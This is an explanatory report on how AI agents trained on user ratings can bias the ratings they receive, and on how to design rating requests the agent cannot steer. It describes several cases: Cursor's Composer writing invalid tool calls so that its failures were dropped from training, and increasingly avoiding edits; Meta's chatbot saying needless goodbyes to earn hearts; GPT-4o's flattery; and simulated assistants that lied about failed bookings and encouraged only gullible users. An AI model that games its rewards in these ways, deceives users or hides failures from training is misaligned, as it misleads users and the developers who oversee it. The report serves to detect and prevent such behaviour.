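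The five-star ceiling limits the gain much more. If the true average is 4.4, a gain of 0.70 is impossible because it would raise the score to 5.1. Real ratings also tend to bunch at the top with a few very low ones, so a normal curve describes them poorly. Suppose 70% of moments would earn five stars, 20% four and 10% one, which gives an average of 4.4 and a standard deviation of 1.2. For an agent that guesses perfectly, the formula predicts a gain of 0.23 from skipping the worst tenth and 2.1 from asking only at the best tenth. The actual gains are 0.38 and 0.6. When most users are already happy, skipping the few bad moments raises the score more than the formula predicts, and asking only at the very best moments raises it much less than predicted.

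### Waiting for good moments and creating them

So far the agent has done the same work and chosen only when to ask for a rating. It can also change the work so that a good moment comes before the request.

Suppose every user brings an easy task, which the assistant always solves, and a hard one, which it solves half the time. Solved tasks earn 4.6 stars and unsolved ones 2.4, as before, and the assistant asks for a rating after the first task. Its average rating is 3.5 if it starts with the hard task and 4.6 if it starts with the easy one. The user gets the same two results either way, but starting with the easy task can delay urgent work, such as repairing a website that is down, while the assistant fixes a spelling mistake.

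An assistant could also create such a moment by splitting a job into many small steps and announcing each one as finished, or by holding back bad news until the user has given a rating. It could also end the conversation warmly, and Meta's chatbots produced more affectionate farewells after training on "Love" reactions.

Creating a good moment to ask for a rating can make the user's experience better or worse, while waiting for one doesn't affect it. Finishing an easy task first may give the user an early chance to correct a misunderstanding, and people may prefer a conversation that ends well. So changing the order of the work isn't proof of manipulation, and should be judged by whether users would still prefer the new order if nobody were collecting ratings.

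### Counting conversations without a rating

When developers train an assistant on ratings, they also have to decide how to treat unrated conversations. Suppose they subtract 3 from each rating, so that good ratings become positive rewards and bad ones negative. Assistant A's average reward is then 1.6 for a solved problem and −0.6 for an unsolved one. The table shows A's average reward under two request policies and four ways of treating unrated conversations.

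| Treatment of unasked conversations | A asks everyone | A asks only after successes |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the average | 0.94 | 1.60 |
| Counted as zero | 0.94 | 1.12 |
| Counted as the worst rating (one star, or −2) | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Counted as the average rating for similar conversations | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Leaving out the unasked conversations, or counting them as zero, rewards A for not asking after failures. Because 3 is subtracted from each rating, a zero is equivalent to three stars, which is more than the 2.4 that a dissatisfied user would give. In general, an agent gains by asking whenever it expects a rating above the value assigned to an unasked conversation. If the developers forgot to subtract 3 and still counted unasked conversations as zero, even a one-star rating would raise the score, and A would do best by asking everyone.

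Counting a missing request as the worst rating has the same result, because no rating the user gives can be lower. The agent then gains nothing by hiding failures, but it is rewarded for pestering people. If unanswered requests also count as one star, the agent gains by asking again or pressing the user to reply. A small penalty for each request would discourage this, but too large a penalty would again make it worthwhile not to ask after failures.

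How the developers treat silence also affects how much the assistant gains from doing better work. Turning a failure into a success raises A's reward for that conversation by 2.2 if it asks everyone, but by only 1.6 if it asks only after successes and silence counts as zero. If the developers instead discard unrated conversations, the failures don't enter training, so training has no data with which to correct them.

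Replacing each missing rating with a typical rating for similar conversations removes the advantage of selective asking in this example. This works only if someone has rated some failures. If A has never asked for a rating after a failure, the developers have no basis for the −0.6.

### Agents that affect whether they see a reward

Computer scientists have studied this problem in a more general form. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the agent sees a reward after every action. In *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption and add a second process, the monitor, which determines whether the agent sees the reward. The agent can influence the monitor, in the simplest case by choosing whether to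 ask to see the reward.

In this model, the agent's goal is to maximise all its rewards, including those it doesn't see. Parisi and colleagues give the example of a household robot that spills water while its owner is out. The spill is as bad as if the owner had been watching, and the robot should not treat the lack of a complaint as approval.

Suppose an agent moves between three places, A, B and C, and sees a reward only if it asks. A round trip between B and C brings +1 and −1, and this total of 0 is the best it can do. A round trip between A and B brings +2 in one direction and −10 in the other. If the agent treats unseen rewards as zero and asks only in the +2 direction, it calculates that the trip earns 2, when it actually loses 8. Assistant A does the same thing when it asks for ratings only after successes.

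Parisi and colleagues then trained agents on a grid of nine squares. Reaching the goal added 1 to an agent's total reward, stepping on certain penalty squares subtracted 10, and asking to see a reward subtracted 0.2. Agents that counted unseen rewards as zero asked only when they were about to reach the goal, and walked over the penalty squares without asking. Agents that ignored unseen rewards asked at every step, despite the deduction. Agents that learned a reward model, here a table of the average reward seen for each action on each square, avoided the penalty squares and stopped asking.

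They prove that this last method eventually finds the best behaviour if three conditions hold: the agent can keep returning to every situation, it sometimes sees the reward for every action there, and any reward it sees is the true one. Selective asking breaks the second condition if nobody ever rates a failure. Coaching and other measurement effects break the third, because the user gives a different rating than they would have given to a neutral request.

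Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, later used neural networks to train a simulated robot to water plants, again with a penalty of 0.2 for asking. This time, counting unseen rewards as zero led the robot to ask constantly, while ignoring them led it to ask when it watered a plant. Both approaches did worse than using a reward model, with which the robot soon stopped asking and performed almost as well as possible. A developer therefore can't assume that a given way of handling unseen rewards will produce the same bad habit in every system.

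In one of the study's tests, the robot saw rewards only in the left half of the room, and the cacti were all in the right half. The robot never saw the penalty for watering a cactus, and it watered cacti about as often as the plants in that half. A reward model trained only on ratings given after successes could overrate failures in the same way.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling reduced this kind of error by training 500 reward models and choosing actions that scored well even under the more pessimistic ones. In a test with unfamiliar plants, the robot watered one kind about a fifth as often as before, while still watering the ordinary plants. Kazemipour, Taylor and Bowling (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, also recommend pessimism about outcomes that an agent can never observe, because it guarantees the best worst-case result. This pessimism leads the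 agent to avoid actions whose results nobody can see, whereas counting every unrated conversation as one star also penalizes familiar work and makes the agent ask for ratings more often.

### Agents that can bias what they learn

The monitored model assumes that a true reward exists whether or not anyone sees it. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, consider an agent that is still learning what its reward should be and whose actions affect what it learns.

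Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the first answer as final. Banking is easier, so the child gets a reward of 10 for pursuing banking if that is the right goal, but only 1 for pursuing medicine if that is the right goal. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can determine the answer by choosing which parent to ask. The researchers call this learning process riggable because the agent can push the expected result in a direction it prefers. If the parents always agree, asking either one only reveals an answer that was already settled, and the process is uninfluenceable.

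In the intermediate case, the agent can influence the process but can't change its expected result, which makes the process "unriggable". Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent should try to win a chess game as White or as Black, and the agent can secretly swap the two goals beforehand. If it does, each goal still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But the agent's goal is now always to make its own side lose, which is much easier than winning.

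By these definitions, a score that an assistant collects through its own requests is riggable. For example, Assistant A can get a score of 3.94 or 4.60 from the same 1,000 conversations by choosing which users to ask.

In simulations, Armstrong and colleagues found two habits that closely parallel behavior in rating requests. One was to avoid asking. Both parents in one simulation would have said "doctor" if asked, but until the agent asked, it treated each career as equally likely to be right. It avoided asking and went for the money, which earned 4.9 by its own measure but −0.1 by the correct standard. Going straight for medicine would have earned 0.9. An assistant that doesn't ask for a rating after a doubtful answer benefits in the same way, because an unrated conversation keeps its neutral value.

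In the other simulation, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", and the mother's answer was the correct one. The agent already knew what she would say but still walked over to hear her, because only an actual answer counted. It earned 9.5 instead of the 9.9 it could have earned by going straight to the money. An assistant wastes a user's time for a similar reason if the user has just thanked it and it interrupts them to collect a five-star rating it is certain to get.

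These agents had an accurate model of the learning process and found the best plan for exploiting that process. A simulation on a twelve-square grid can't show how often an assistant trained on ratings would learn the same behavior.

Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to use the answer the agent would have received under a fixed default policy. In their simulations, the default was to go straight to the mother, so asking the father could no longer change the goal. For an assistant, this would mean using the ratings that a fixed request policy would have produced and ignoring any the assistant collected in other ways.

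The remedy requires the designers to decide a lot in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it is running. The designers would also have to fix more than the request. If the policy always asks for a rating after the first task, the assistant can't choose when to ask, but it can still do the easy task first.

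## What AI systems trained on user reactions have learned

An AI agent that can't choose when to ask for a rating can still change what happens just before users give one. Meta's chatbot learned to do this when the company trained it to get more heart reactions. The chatbot didn't ask for ratings, but users could press and hold any of its messages to add a heart, and they did so for about 0.1% of them.

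### Meta's heart reactions

To train the reward model, Meta collected a million of the chatbot's messages and labelled each 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if not. Because hearts are rare, Meta oversampled the messages that had one until they made up 10% of the data. The reward model learned to predict how likely a reply was to receive a heart, given the conversation so far.

The chatbot then wrote four replies to each prompt. For some prompts, training made it more likely to produce the reply with the highest predicted chance of a heart. For others, Meta scored the replies for helpfulness or safety instead. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* compares three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight Meta gave to predicted hearts. Meta randomly assigned each user to one version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

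| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Heart reactions compared with the baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Replies ending in a follow-up question | – | About half as many | About half as many |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

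A 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. Meta's 95% confidence interval is 19% to 37% for the increase and just under 1% to 19% for the moderate version. Both intervals are probably too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, even though one user may have sent many.

The chatbot's goodbyes increased because users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart, presumably because those users had got what they wanted. The reward model learned to associate goodbyes with hearts, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye whether or not the user was satisfied or wanted to stop.

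In one of Meta's examples, a user greets the chatbot, which replies that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. In another, a user says their day is going badly. The baseline version ends its reply by asking what is on their mind, while the version trained on hearts ends with encouragement and a list of resources. The aggressive version sometimes said "bye" turn after turn, mostly when the user's messages were unclear. Meta does not report how many conversations the chatbot closed needlessly, and users may have welcomed some of the extra farewells.

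The farewells themselves probably account for little of the 28% increase in hearts. If a message containing "bye" attracts hearts at twice the average rate, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%. The most likely cause of the rest is the chatbot's more cheerful tone, since the largest gains came in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat.

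Meta's table of results lists visible reward hacking only for the aggressive version, but the moderate version seems to show it too. The moderate version said "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline and asked half as many follow-up questions. The goodbye to the user who had just said hello also came from the moderate version.

### Why this is the closest parallel

Meta's chatbot is the closest published case to an agent timing its own rating requests. An agent that sends requests could wait for a success moment, but this chatbot had none to send, so training could only change the conversation itself, and training moved conversations towards the point where users tend to react. If the chatbot had also controlled a rating prompt, training would very likely have taught it to show the prompt at the goodbye, though nobody has tested this.

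The labels probably contributed, because a message without a heart counted as 0 whether the user hated it, liked it or never used hearts. Training therefore rewarded replies only for making a heart more likely. Counting a missing rating as the worst possible rating creates the same incentive.

Hearts also come disproportionately from conversations involving companionship, recommendations and personal writing. Users seldom give one to a refusal, so the reward model tended to score refusals lower even when refusing was right. It was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones. Meta had chosen hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. But people who like a chatbot will both give hearts and come back, so this doesn't show that earning more hearts brings anyone back. Meta warns that the goodbyes may please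 users in the short term but reduce longer-term use.

Meta limited the problem by testing several weights and avoiding the highest. It also suggests rewarding hearts only when a reply scores well for helpfulness. A helpful reply may end a conversation when the user wants to, but it wouldn't say goodbye five times in a row.

### Thumbs-up reactions to AI characters

A second Meta team found a similar bias in a different product. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from the preferences of trained annotators. The team also trained models to predict user actions, such as giving a thumbs-up or sending another message within ten minutes.

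Users typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where phrases such as "have a good night" are common. They also tended to rate concrete answers rather than the clarifying questions that came before them. If someone asks for a good restaurant, they give the thumbs-up to the reply that names one, not to the earlier reply that asks which city they are in, even though that question made the good answer possible. A model trained to predict thumbs-up therefore scored long answers higher than clarifying questions.

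The mix of positive and negative reactions also varied by activity, for example between romantic role-play and image generation, so the predictor could score well by recognising the activity without judging the reply. It also relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

Nie and colleagues give no figures for these biases, but because of them they decided not to train the chatbot directly to maximise predicted reactions. They used two of the predictions, thumbs-up and continuing the conversation, only as extra scores for ranking candidate replies when selecting training examples. These two scores may partly offset each other, since a friendly goodbye can earn a thumbs-up but gives the user little reason to write again.

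They also cite the failure of their twelfth version, V12, as a reason for caution. Before release, the team measured how often a reward model scored a new version's replies higher than the previous version's. On conversations from the public, successful versions usually won 50–65% of these comparisons. V12 won 70.7%, but only 43.7% on internal test conversations. In a week-long live test, the share of days on which people used V12 barely changed (+0.05%), and those who used it did so 2.9% less.

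The team attributes V12's failure to overfitting. V12 had learned to produce replies that got high scores from the reward model, but those scores were unreliable because the replies differed too much from the reward model's training examples. V12 also used far more emojis, which the team then reduced. Emojis alone can't explain the failure, since the previous version also used many more emojis, yet it increased use of the system by 18.2%.

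V12 shows that a sharp rise in predicted approval can accompany a fall in use. Nie and colleagues mention its failure when they explain why they limited the use of reactions, but they don't say that thumbs-up reactions were its training target. The team now tries to keep the win rate below 65%, with 60% as the ideal.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered and agreed with users too much, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

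OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

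That early assessment doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI wrote only that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable responses and had "likely" amplified the shift.

Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in a small live test seemed to like it. The company's live tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, side-by-side preferences and usage, so the same kind of reaction helped both to train the update and to approve it. A model that had learned to earn thumbs-up through flattery would do well on such a test. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process at the time. It promised to add one, and to block releases over behaviour problems even when the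 live tests look good.

The GPT-4o rollback is weaker evidence about the timing of ratings than Meta's heart reactions, because GPT-4o changed what it said to users, and OpenAI's account doesn't mention any change in when they reacted. Nie and colleagues argue that reactions left during polite goodbyes teach a model the same kind of flattery that GPT-4o showed.

### A coding agent that avoided being judged

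The clearest case of a deployed system avoiding bad scores is Composer, the AI agent built into the code editor made by the company Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a company post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how Cursor trains the agent on its users' responses (discussed in AI Beat's *The agent learns to dodge*, March 2026). Cursor doesn't need to ask for a rating because it records what users do, such as whether they keep the agent's edits or send a dissatisfied follow-up. It can release a retrained version as often as every five hours.

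Composer calls tools to do things such as read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which Composer had written an invalid tool call. Composer learned to write invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

This commercial product had the same problem as an average that leaves out unrated conversations, except that Composer removed its own failures from the data by making them invalid.

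Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Asking is often right, but Cursor's reward function did not penalize asking too much, and the agent made fewer and fewer edits until the company noticed and changed the function. Meta's thumbs-up data had the opposite bias, against clarifying questions. Whether training produces too many questions or too few seems to depend much more on which replies can gain or lose reward than on what the user needs to be asked.

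Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" the trick with broken calls and used it deliberately. Their post gives no evidence of intent, and the behaviour can be explained without it. If some accidental broken calls happen on hard tasks, training that penalises honest failures but ignores broken calls will make broken calls more common on those tasks. The post also doesn't report how often either habit occurred.

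According to the post, cheating is harder to get away with when real people are trying to get work done, so each attempt serves as a kind of bug report. That is true only if users' complaints affect the reward. Users could see when a task failed after a broken tool call, but Cursor's training discarded those examples.

### Simulated users who are easy to influence

Before most of these reports appeared, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what might happen in the worst case in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

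In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to book a flight, for example, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users gave bad feedback when the assistant admitted the error. After training, it told them the booking had succeeded, talked them out of the trip, or carried on as if it had not tried to book. When the researchers had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the lies stopped, but the assistant more often steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

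In another scenario, users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug use. The researchers made only some of them "gameable", meaning they would reward an assistant for encouraging them. When 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background information, encouraged only them, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. In the main experiment, that information implied that the gameable users were gullible or over-dependent, but the result held without such an obvious clue.

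An agent that sent rating requests only to people likely to be generous would need the same ability to tell users apart. The experiments show that training on feedback alone can produce this ability, but not that it would appear among real users, because the researchers chose scenarios where they expected trouble and wrote the instructions for how simulated users would react. The models also had no control over who gave feedback. Williams and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues in which training taught models to mislead human evaluators about whether answers were correct, though it used annotators rather than ordinary users.

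The later reports from Meta, OpenAI and Cursor confirm part of the concern, as training on real users' reactions led to flattery, early goodbyes and avoided edits. None of these reports describes a model that singled out people who were easy to influence, but a company that looked only at averages could miss this behaviour. In the simulations where 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

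### Who asks for ratings in current products

Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that let users rate replies without being asked. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that if someone rates a ChatGPT reply, the company may train on the entire conversation, even if that person has opted out of training. Anthropic, which makes Claude, stores the whole conversation for up to five years after a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and may also use it for training.

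Other products prompt users for feedback. The table compares some of them, based on Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code (Anthropic's *Data usage*), a guide for businesses that put a customer-service chatbot on their website (Quickchat AI's *Conversation Rating*) and the help page for a workplace assistant (InDebted's *Giving feedback*). It also includes Cursor for contrast.

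| Product | Who or what starts the request | Rule | Use of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Claude thumbs buttons | The user | Whenever the user likes | May train models, together with the conversation |
| Claude Code session survey | The software | A set probability | Measures satisfaction; cannot train models |
| Quickchat AI website chatbot | The software | After the second AI message, after 30 minutes of inactivity, or when the user closes the chat | Summary for the business |
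| InDebted assistant | The software | Under a particular answer; returns later if dismissed | Improves the assistant's prompts and context |
| Cursor's Composer | Nobody | The system records edits and follow-ups | Trains new versions |

In products that ask users for ratings, the software triggers the request according to a rule that people wrote. None of the products' documentation describes the model itself as controlling these requests.

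Claude Code's survey, "How is Claude doing this session?", comes closest to a random sample. Users can set the probability that it appears. The vendor Agnost AI says it appears in 0.5% of sessions, but this figure is unconfirmed. The survey records only the rating. A separate question then asks for permission to upload the session's transcript, which Anthropic also promises not to use for training.

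Even a random survey covers only the sessions that qualify for it. According to brewpirate's *Telemetry / Misc*, an unofficial copy of the settings guide, the probability applies "when eligible". If only long sessions were eligible, the survey would miss people who gave up early, as Steam's prompt does. Under Quickchat AI's rule, people can still receive a request even if they close the chat in frustration. SAP's *AI User Feedback*, a design guideline for business apps, calls for showing the pop-up when an AI experience is complete, which could leave out tasks that users abandon.

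ChatGPT also displays questions such as "Is this conversation helpful so far?", judging by the Greasy Fork page for *chatgpt Set GPT Feedback Display*, a browser script that shows or hides them. The answers could mean very different things depending on whether ChatGPT asks at random or after a user says "thanks".

Customers can also run surveys. Anthropic's *Create surveys for your organization* explains that administrators on Claude's Enterprise plans write the questions and choose which employees see them. An administrator who wanted to justify the purchase could survey only the most enthusiastic users, and the resulting bias would not come from the model.

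A chatbot trained on its ratings could learn to delay bad news until its third message, even under a fixed rule like Quickchat AI's. This is only an inference from what Meta's chatbot did with goodbyes.

### From human staff to AI agents

The forecast that AI agents will skip rating requests after failures, or plead for five stars, is based mainly on the behaviour of call-centre managers and car salespeople. None of the reports from Meta, OpenAI and Cursor describes a model that asked users for a high rating.

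An agent could learn to plead for high ratings without having a salesperson's motives, but it would have to produce such a plea at least occasionally before training could strengthen it. The simulations suggest that this condition is easily met. The models that Williams and colleagues started with had been through safety training and behaved well in almost every scenario, yet chance variation between their replies was enough for harmful habits to emerge within a few rounds. Similarly, an assistant that occasionally ended a reply with "a five-star rating would really help me" could learn to add it every time if users responded to it as car buyers do.

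## Setting up requests that the rated agent cannot steer

If a separate system sends the rating requests, an AI agent can't ask only satisfied users for ratings. Using a separate system is the first of six steps, and the other five block less direct ways of steering the score. The steps protect only the request, so an agent can still influence the score through the conversation itself, for example by flattering every user.

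### A precedent from American hospitals

Hospitals in the United States have an incentive to steer their ratings. Medicare publishes the results of its patient survey, HCAHPS, and since October 2012 has also used the top-box scores to help set hospitals' payments. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, therefore keeps hospitals from controlling most of the survey.

A hospital sends its list of discharged patients to a CMS-approved survey company. The company removes patients who don't qualify, such as children and patients discharged to nursing homes, and draws a random sample from the rest. It must make first contact with each sampled patient between 48 hours and 42 days after discharge, and it stops collecting answers 49 days after that contact. According to CMS's *Introduction to HCAHPS Survey Training* (2026), 18 approved companies handled 99.98% of surveys in the second quarter of 2025,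 and 18 hospitals that ran their own survey handled the rest. Under CMS's *HCAHPS Minimum Business Requirements* (2025), neither group may subcontract the sampling.

These rules come from version 19.0 of the survey guidelines, which CMS issued in October 2024. An addendum covers patients discharged from July 2026 onward, and CMS states on its *Quality Assurance* page that it will not release a new version this year.

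The hospital could still influence who is surveyed, because it supplies the list and could leave off patients who had complained. CMS's *HCAHPS DRAFT Quality Assurance Guidelines V19.0* (2024) strongly encourages hospitals to send the whole list. A hospital that leaves patients out must tell the survey company how many it removed for each permitted reason.

### Step 1: Send requests from a separate system

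The agent should have no tool, command or phrase that triggers a rating request, so that it can't request ratings only after successes.

The agent also shouldn't be able to tell whether a request is coming, or it could learn to try harder in conversations where it expects one. The simplest safeguard is to draw the sample after the conversation has ended. Similarly, nurses at a hospital that surveys only some of its patients can't tell which ones will be surveyed, because the survey company draws its sample after those patients have gone home.

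An agent can still influence which conversations can be selected for a rating request. Cursor's Composer kept its likely failures out of the training data by writing invalid tool calls. If only "completed" tasks qualified for a rating, an agent could similarly avoid ratings on likely failures by leaving those tasks unfinished. A conversation should therefore qualify as soon as the user sends a first message, whether or not the agent finishes the task.

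Rating requests sent at random can be tactless. A cheerful pop-up may reach someone who has just told the agent about a death in the family. Developers can set a rule to exclude such conversations, but the agent shouldn't decide which ones qualify, and the developer should publish how many the rule excludes.

A separate system can also break without anyone noticing. CMS's *Addendum to the HCAHPS Quality Assurance Guidelines V19.0* (2026) requires organisations that survey by web to send test emails to their own staff at least once a quarter, to check that the survey arrives. A developer could do the same with test accounts.

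### Step 2: Choose at random and record the probability

The system should give every qualifying conversation a known chance of getting a rating request and record that chance, even for conversations it doesn't pick. This also restrains the developer, who might otherwise send requests mainly to loyal customers.

The chances don't have to be equal. CMS gives the example of a hospital that samples ten patients from each of three units, which discharged 20, 40 and 100 people. The patients' chances of selection are then 50%, 25% and 10%. Suppose all 30 reply and the units average 9, 8 and 7 out of 10. The plain average of the replies is 8.0, which gives the small, popular unit too much influence. Dividing by the request probability, a, corrects this:

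Weighted average = sum of (rating / a) / sum of (1 / a)

The result is 7.5, the same as if every patient had given their unit's average. The method works only if every kind of conversation has some chance of being selected. CMS also requires that every eligible patient have some chance of selection, and hospitals need its approval to use unequal chances.

Developers should also choose the sample in advance and try to contact everyone in it. CMS requires survey companies to do this even after they have enough answers. Without that rule, a hospital could stop surveying when its score happened to be high, and people who reply quickly would count for too much.

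Random selection brings in fewer replies than asking at well-chosen moments. It also leaves a selection effect if unhappy users ignore the request more often than happy ones.

### How many requests to send

Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 stars and the developer wants a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.1 stars. The number of replies needed is:

n = (1.96 × 1.2 / 0.1)² ≈ 553.2, or 554 after rounding up

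If 15% of users answer, getting 554 replies takes about 3,700 requests. For an agent with 50,000 conversations a month, collecting that many replies in one month would mean giving each conversation about a 7.4% chance of a rating request. Halving the margin of error requires four times as many replies.

| Margin of error | Replies needed | Requests at a 15% response rate |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.2 stars | 139 | about 930 |
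| ±0.1 stars | 554 | about 3,700 |
| ±0.05 stars | 2,213 | about 14,800 |

Comparing two agents takes more replies, because chance affects both averages. Estimating the difference to within 0.1 stars takes 1,107 replies per agent, or about 7,400 requests per agent. These figures are for independent replies, so a developer who collects several ratings from the same people needs more.

CMS calculates its sample size in a similar way. It asks for at least 300 completed surveys per hospital per year and tells hospitals to aim for 335 to leave a margin. If 17% of discharged patients don't qualify and 26% of the rest reply, about 21.6% of discharges lead to a completed survey. The hospital must then sample 335 / 0.216, or about 1,551 discharges a year. CMS doesn't endorse using the results to compare wards or individual staff, partly because each would need a large sample of its own. A developer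 who wants to compare ten versions of an agent would likewise need a large sample for each version.

A larger sample narrows the margin of error but doesn't correct for bias from users who don't respond. If the 85% who ignored the request would have rated 0.3 stars lower on average than those who answered, the reported score is about 0.26 stars too high, more than twice the margin of error.

### Step 3: Fix the wording, scale and time window

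Every user should see the same question and the same scale after the same delay. This prevents pleas for high scores, leading questions and colour-coded answers, and stops anyone from moving the request to a moment when the user is happier. CMS even prescribes the subject line and text of survey emails (*HCAHPS Quality Assurance Guidelines V19.0 Summary of Changes*, 2024).

The developer should test the form before finalizing it, because small details can matter. In *Meeting Effectiveness and Inclusiveness*, Hosseinkashi, Tankelevitch and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) studied ratings that people gave as they left online meetings. The software chose meetings at random and asked everyone there how effective the meeting was and how included they had felt. Of those who answered, 82% gave five stars for effectiveness and 86% for inclusion.

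In the original version of the survey, anyone who gave less than five stars got a second page listing 13 possible improvements. The team ran a six-week randomised experiment with about 8,000 users, comparing this version with one that differed only in not having that page. Significantly fewer people gave five stars to both questions when the page was removed. Some users had probably learned that giving a perfect score was the quickest way to finish the survey.

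The team also emailed 2,000 employees and randomly gave each of them either stars or labels running from "Not Effective" to "Very Effective". Four of the five labels were at least mildly favourable, so people could express a reservation without seeming to condemn the meeting. Answers on effectiveness varied much more with labels. Their entropy, a measure of spread that can reach 2.32 bits on a five-point scale, was 2.07 with labels and 1.44 with stars. Only about 350 people replied, and more varied answers aren't necessarily more accurate. But if nearly everyone picks the top answer, the ratings can't distinguish good work from excellent work.

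Google has long run a survey of this kind inside its own software. *HaTS*, a 2014 case study by Müller and Sedley, describes these Happiness Tracking Surveys, which collect users' attitudes on a large scale and over time. Trends in the responses are hard to interpret if the form keeps changing. Google added smiley faces to the survey's labelled satisfaction scale so that more people would notice it and respond, but images can also affect the answers. *To Smiley, Or Not To Smiley?* describes research that Google designed to guide the use of smileys. A developer who wants to change a form can show the old and new versions to random halves of users for a while and measure the difference.

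CMS has run several experiments since 2006 to compare surveys by post, phone and web, and has used the results to correct scores. It once subtracted 8.6 points from phone ratings of quietness, for example. An AI developer who sends some rating requests in the chat and others by email should assign the method at random, or use only one.

CMS also adjusts for how long after discharge patients reply. It ranks each hospital's completed surveys for the month by this delay and treats the rank as a factor that affects answers, along with age, education and health. The adjustment is limited evidence about timing, because patients decide when to reply and those who reply promptly may differ from those who reply late. The two Korean experiments that randomly varied the delay of reminders found a negligible effect on ratings, so applying the same delay to everyone matters more than finding the ideal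 delay.

For an AI agent, the delay should run from the user's first message, because the agent could choose when to declare a job finished. Some requests will then arrive while the agent is still working, so long jobs need a longer delay. An agent that learned the length of the delay could also hold back bad news until after the request.

### Step 4: Forbid the agent to mention ratings

Even if a separate system sends the request, an agent could tell every user that anything below five stars counts as a failure. Car dealers do this with surveys that the carmaker runs.

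CMS's ban on influencing patients is detailed. Under the draft guidelines, hospital staff may not:

- wear badges that say "10" or "Always"
- say that the hospital hopes for a particular answer, or imply that anyone will benefit from it
- offer any incentive to take part
- show patients the questionnaire before the survey company contacts them.

CMS lists no changes to these rules among the major revisions in the final version. Hospitals may tell patients that they might receive a survey and encourage them to fill it in.

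The ban also covers language that resembles the survey's wording. For example, the draft rules out a poster reading "Our doctors and nurses always listen carefully to you" because "always" is the best available answer to many of the questions. An agent could learn to influence ratings in the same way by ending each conversation with "I'm glad that was excellent" if "excellent" were the top label on the scale.

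If a hospital breaks the rules, CMS may not publish its scores, which can reduce its Medicare payments. But CMS can't hear what a nurse tells a patient, whereas an AI developer usually has a record of everything the agent wrote. The developer can search those records for words such as "stars", "survey" and "feedback", and for the labels on the rating scale.

Conversations in which the agent mentions ratings should stay in the training data with a penalty. If they were deleted, an agent could remove its failures from the data by mentioning ratings whenever a task was going badly, just as Composer's failures were left out when its invalid calls were not counted.

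The ban slightly inconveniences users who ask how to complain or leave a rating, so the agent needs a standard reply for them, such as a link to the feedback page. The ban also can't cover every appeal for sympathy, because some, such as "I've worked really hard on this for you", don't mention a rating.

Hospitals must also keep staff from learning which of their patients responded. An agent that remembers past conversations should have no access to individual ratings, or it could learn which users rate generously. Telling users that the agent can't see their ratings may not change their answers. When Hosseinkashi and colleagues added a promise of anonymity to a survey emailed to employees, the ratings were no different.

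### Step 5: Decide beforehand how to treat missing ratings

When rating requests are sent at random, the developer can safely leave conversations without a request out of the average, because the agent had no influence over which ones were chosen. Unanswered requests are harder to handle, since a user's decision to reply may depend on how the conversation went. A developer can fill in each missing rating with the typical rating for similar conversations, which removes the agent's incentive to discourage dissatisfied users from replying.

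The developer should write this rule down before seeing any ratings. Otherwise they could try several rules and keep the one that gives the best score. The filled-in ratings will still be too high if unhappy users reply less often than happy users who had similar conversations. Publishing the response rate next to the score, as CMS does for hospitals, at least shows readers how much of the score is estimated.

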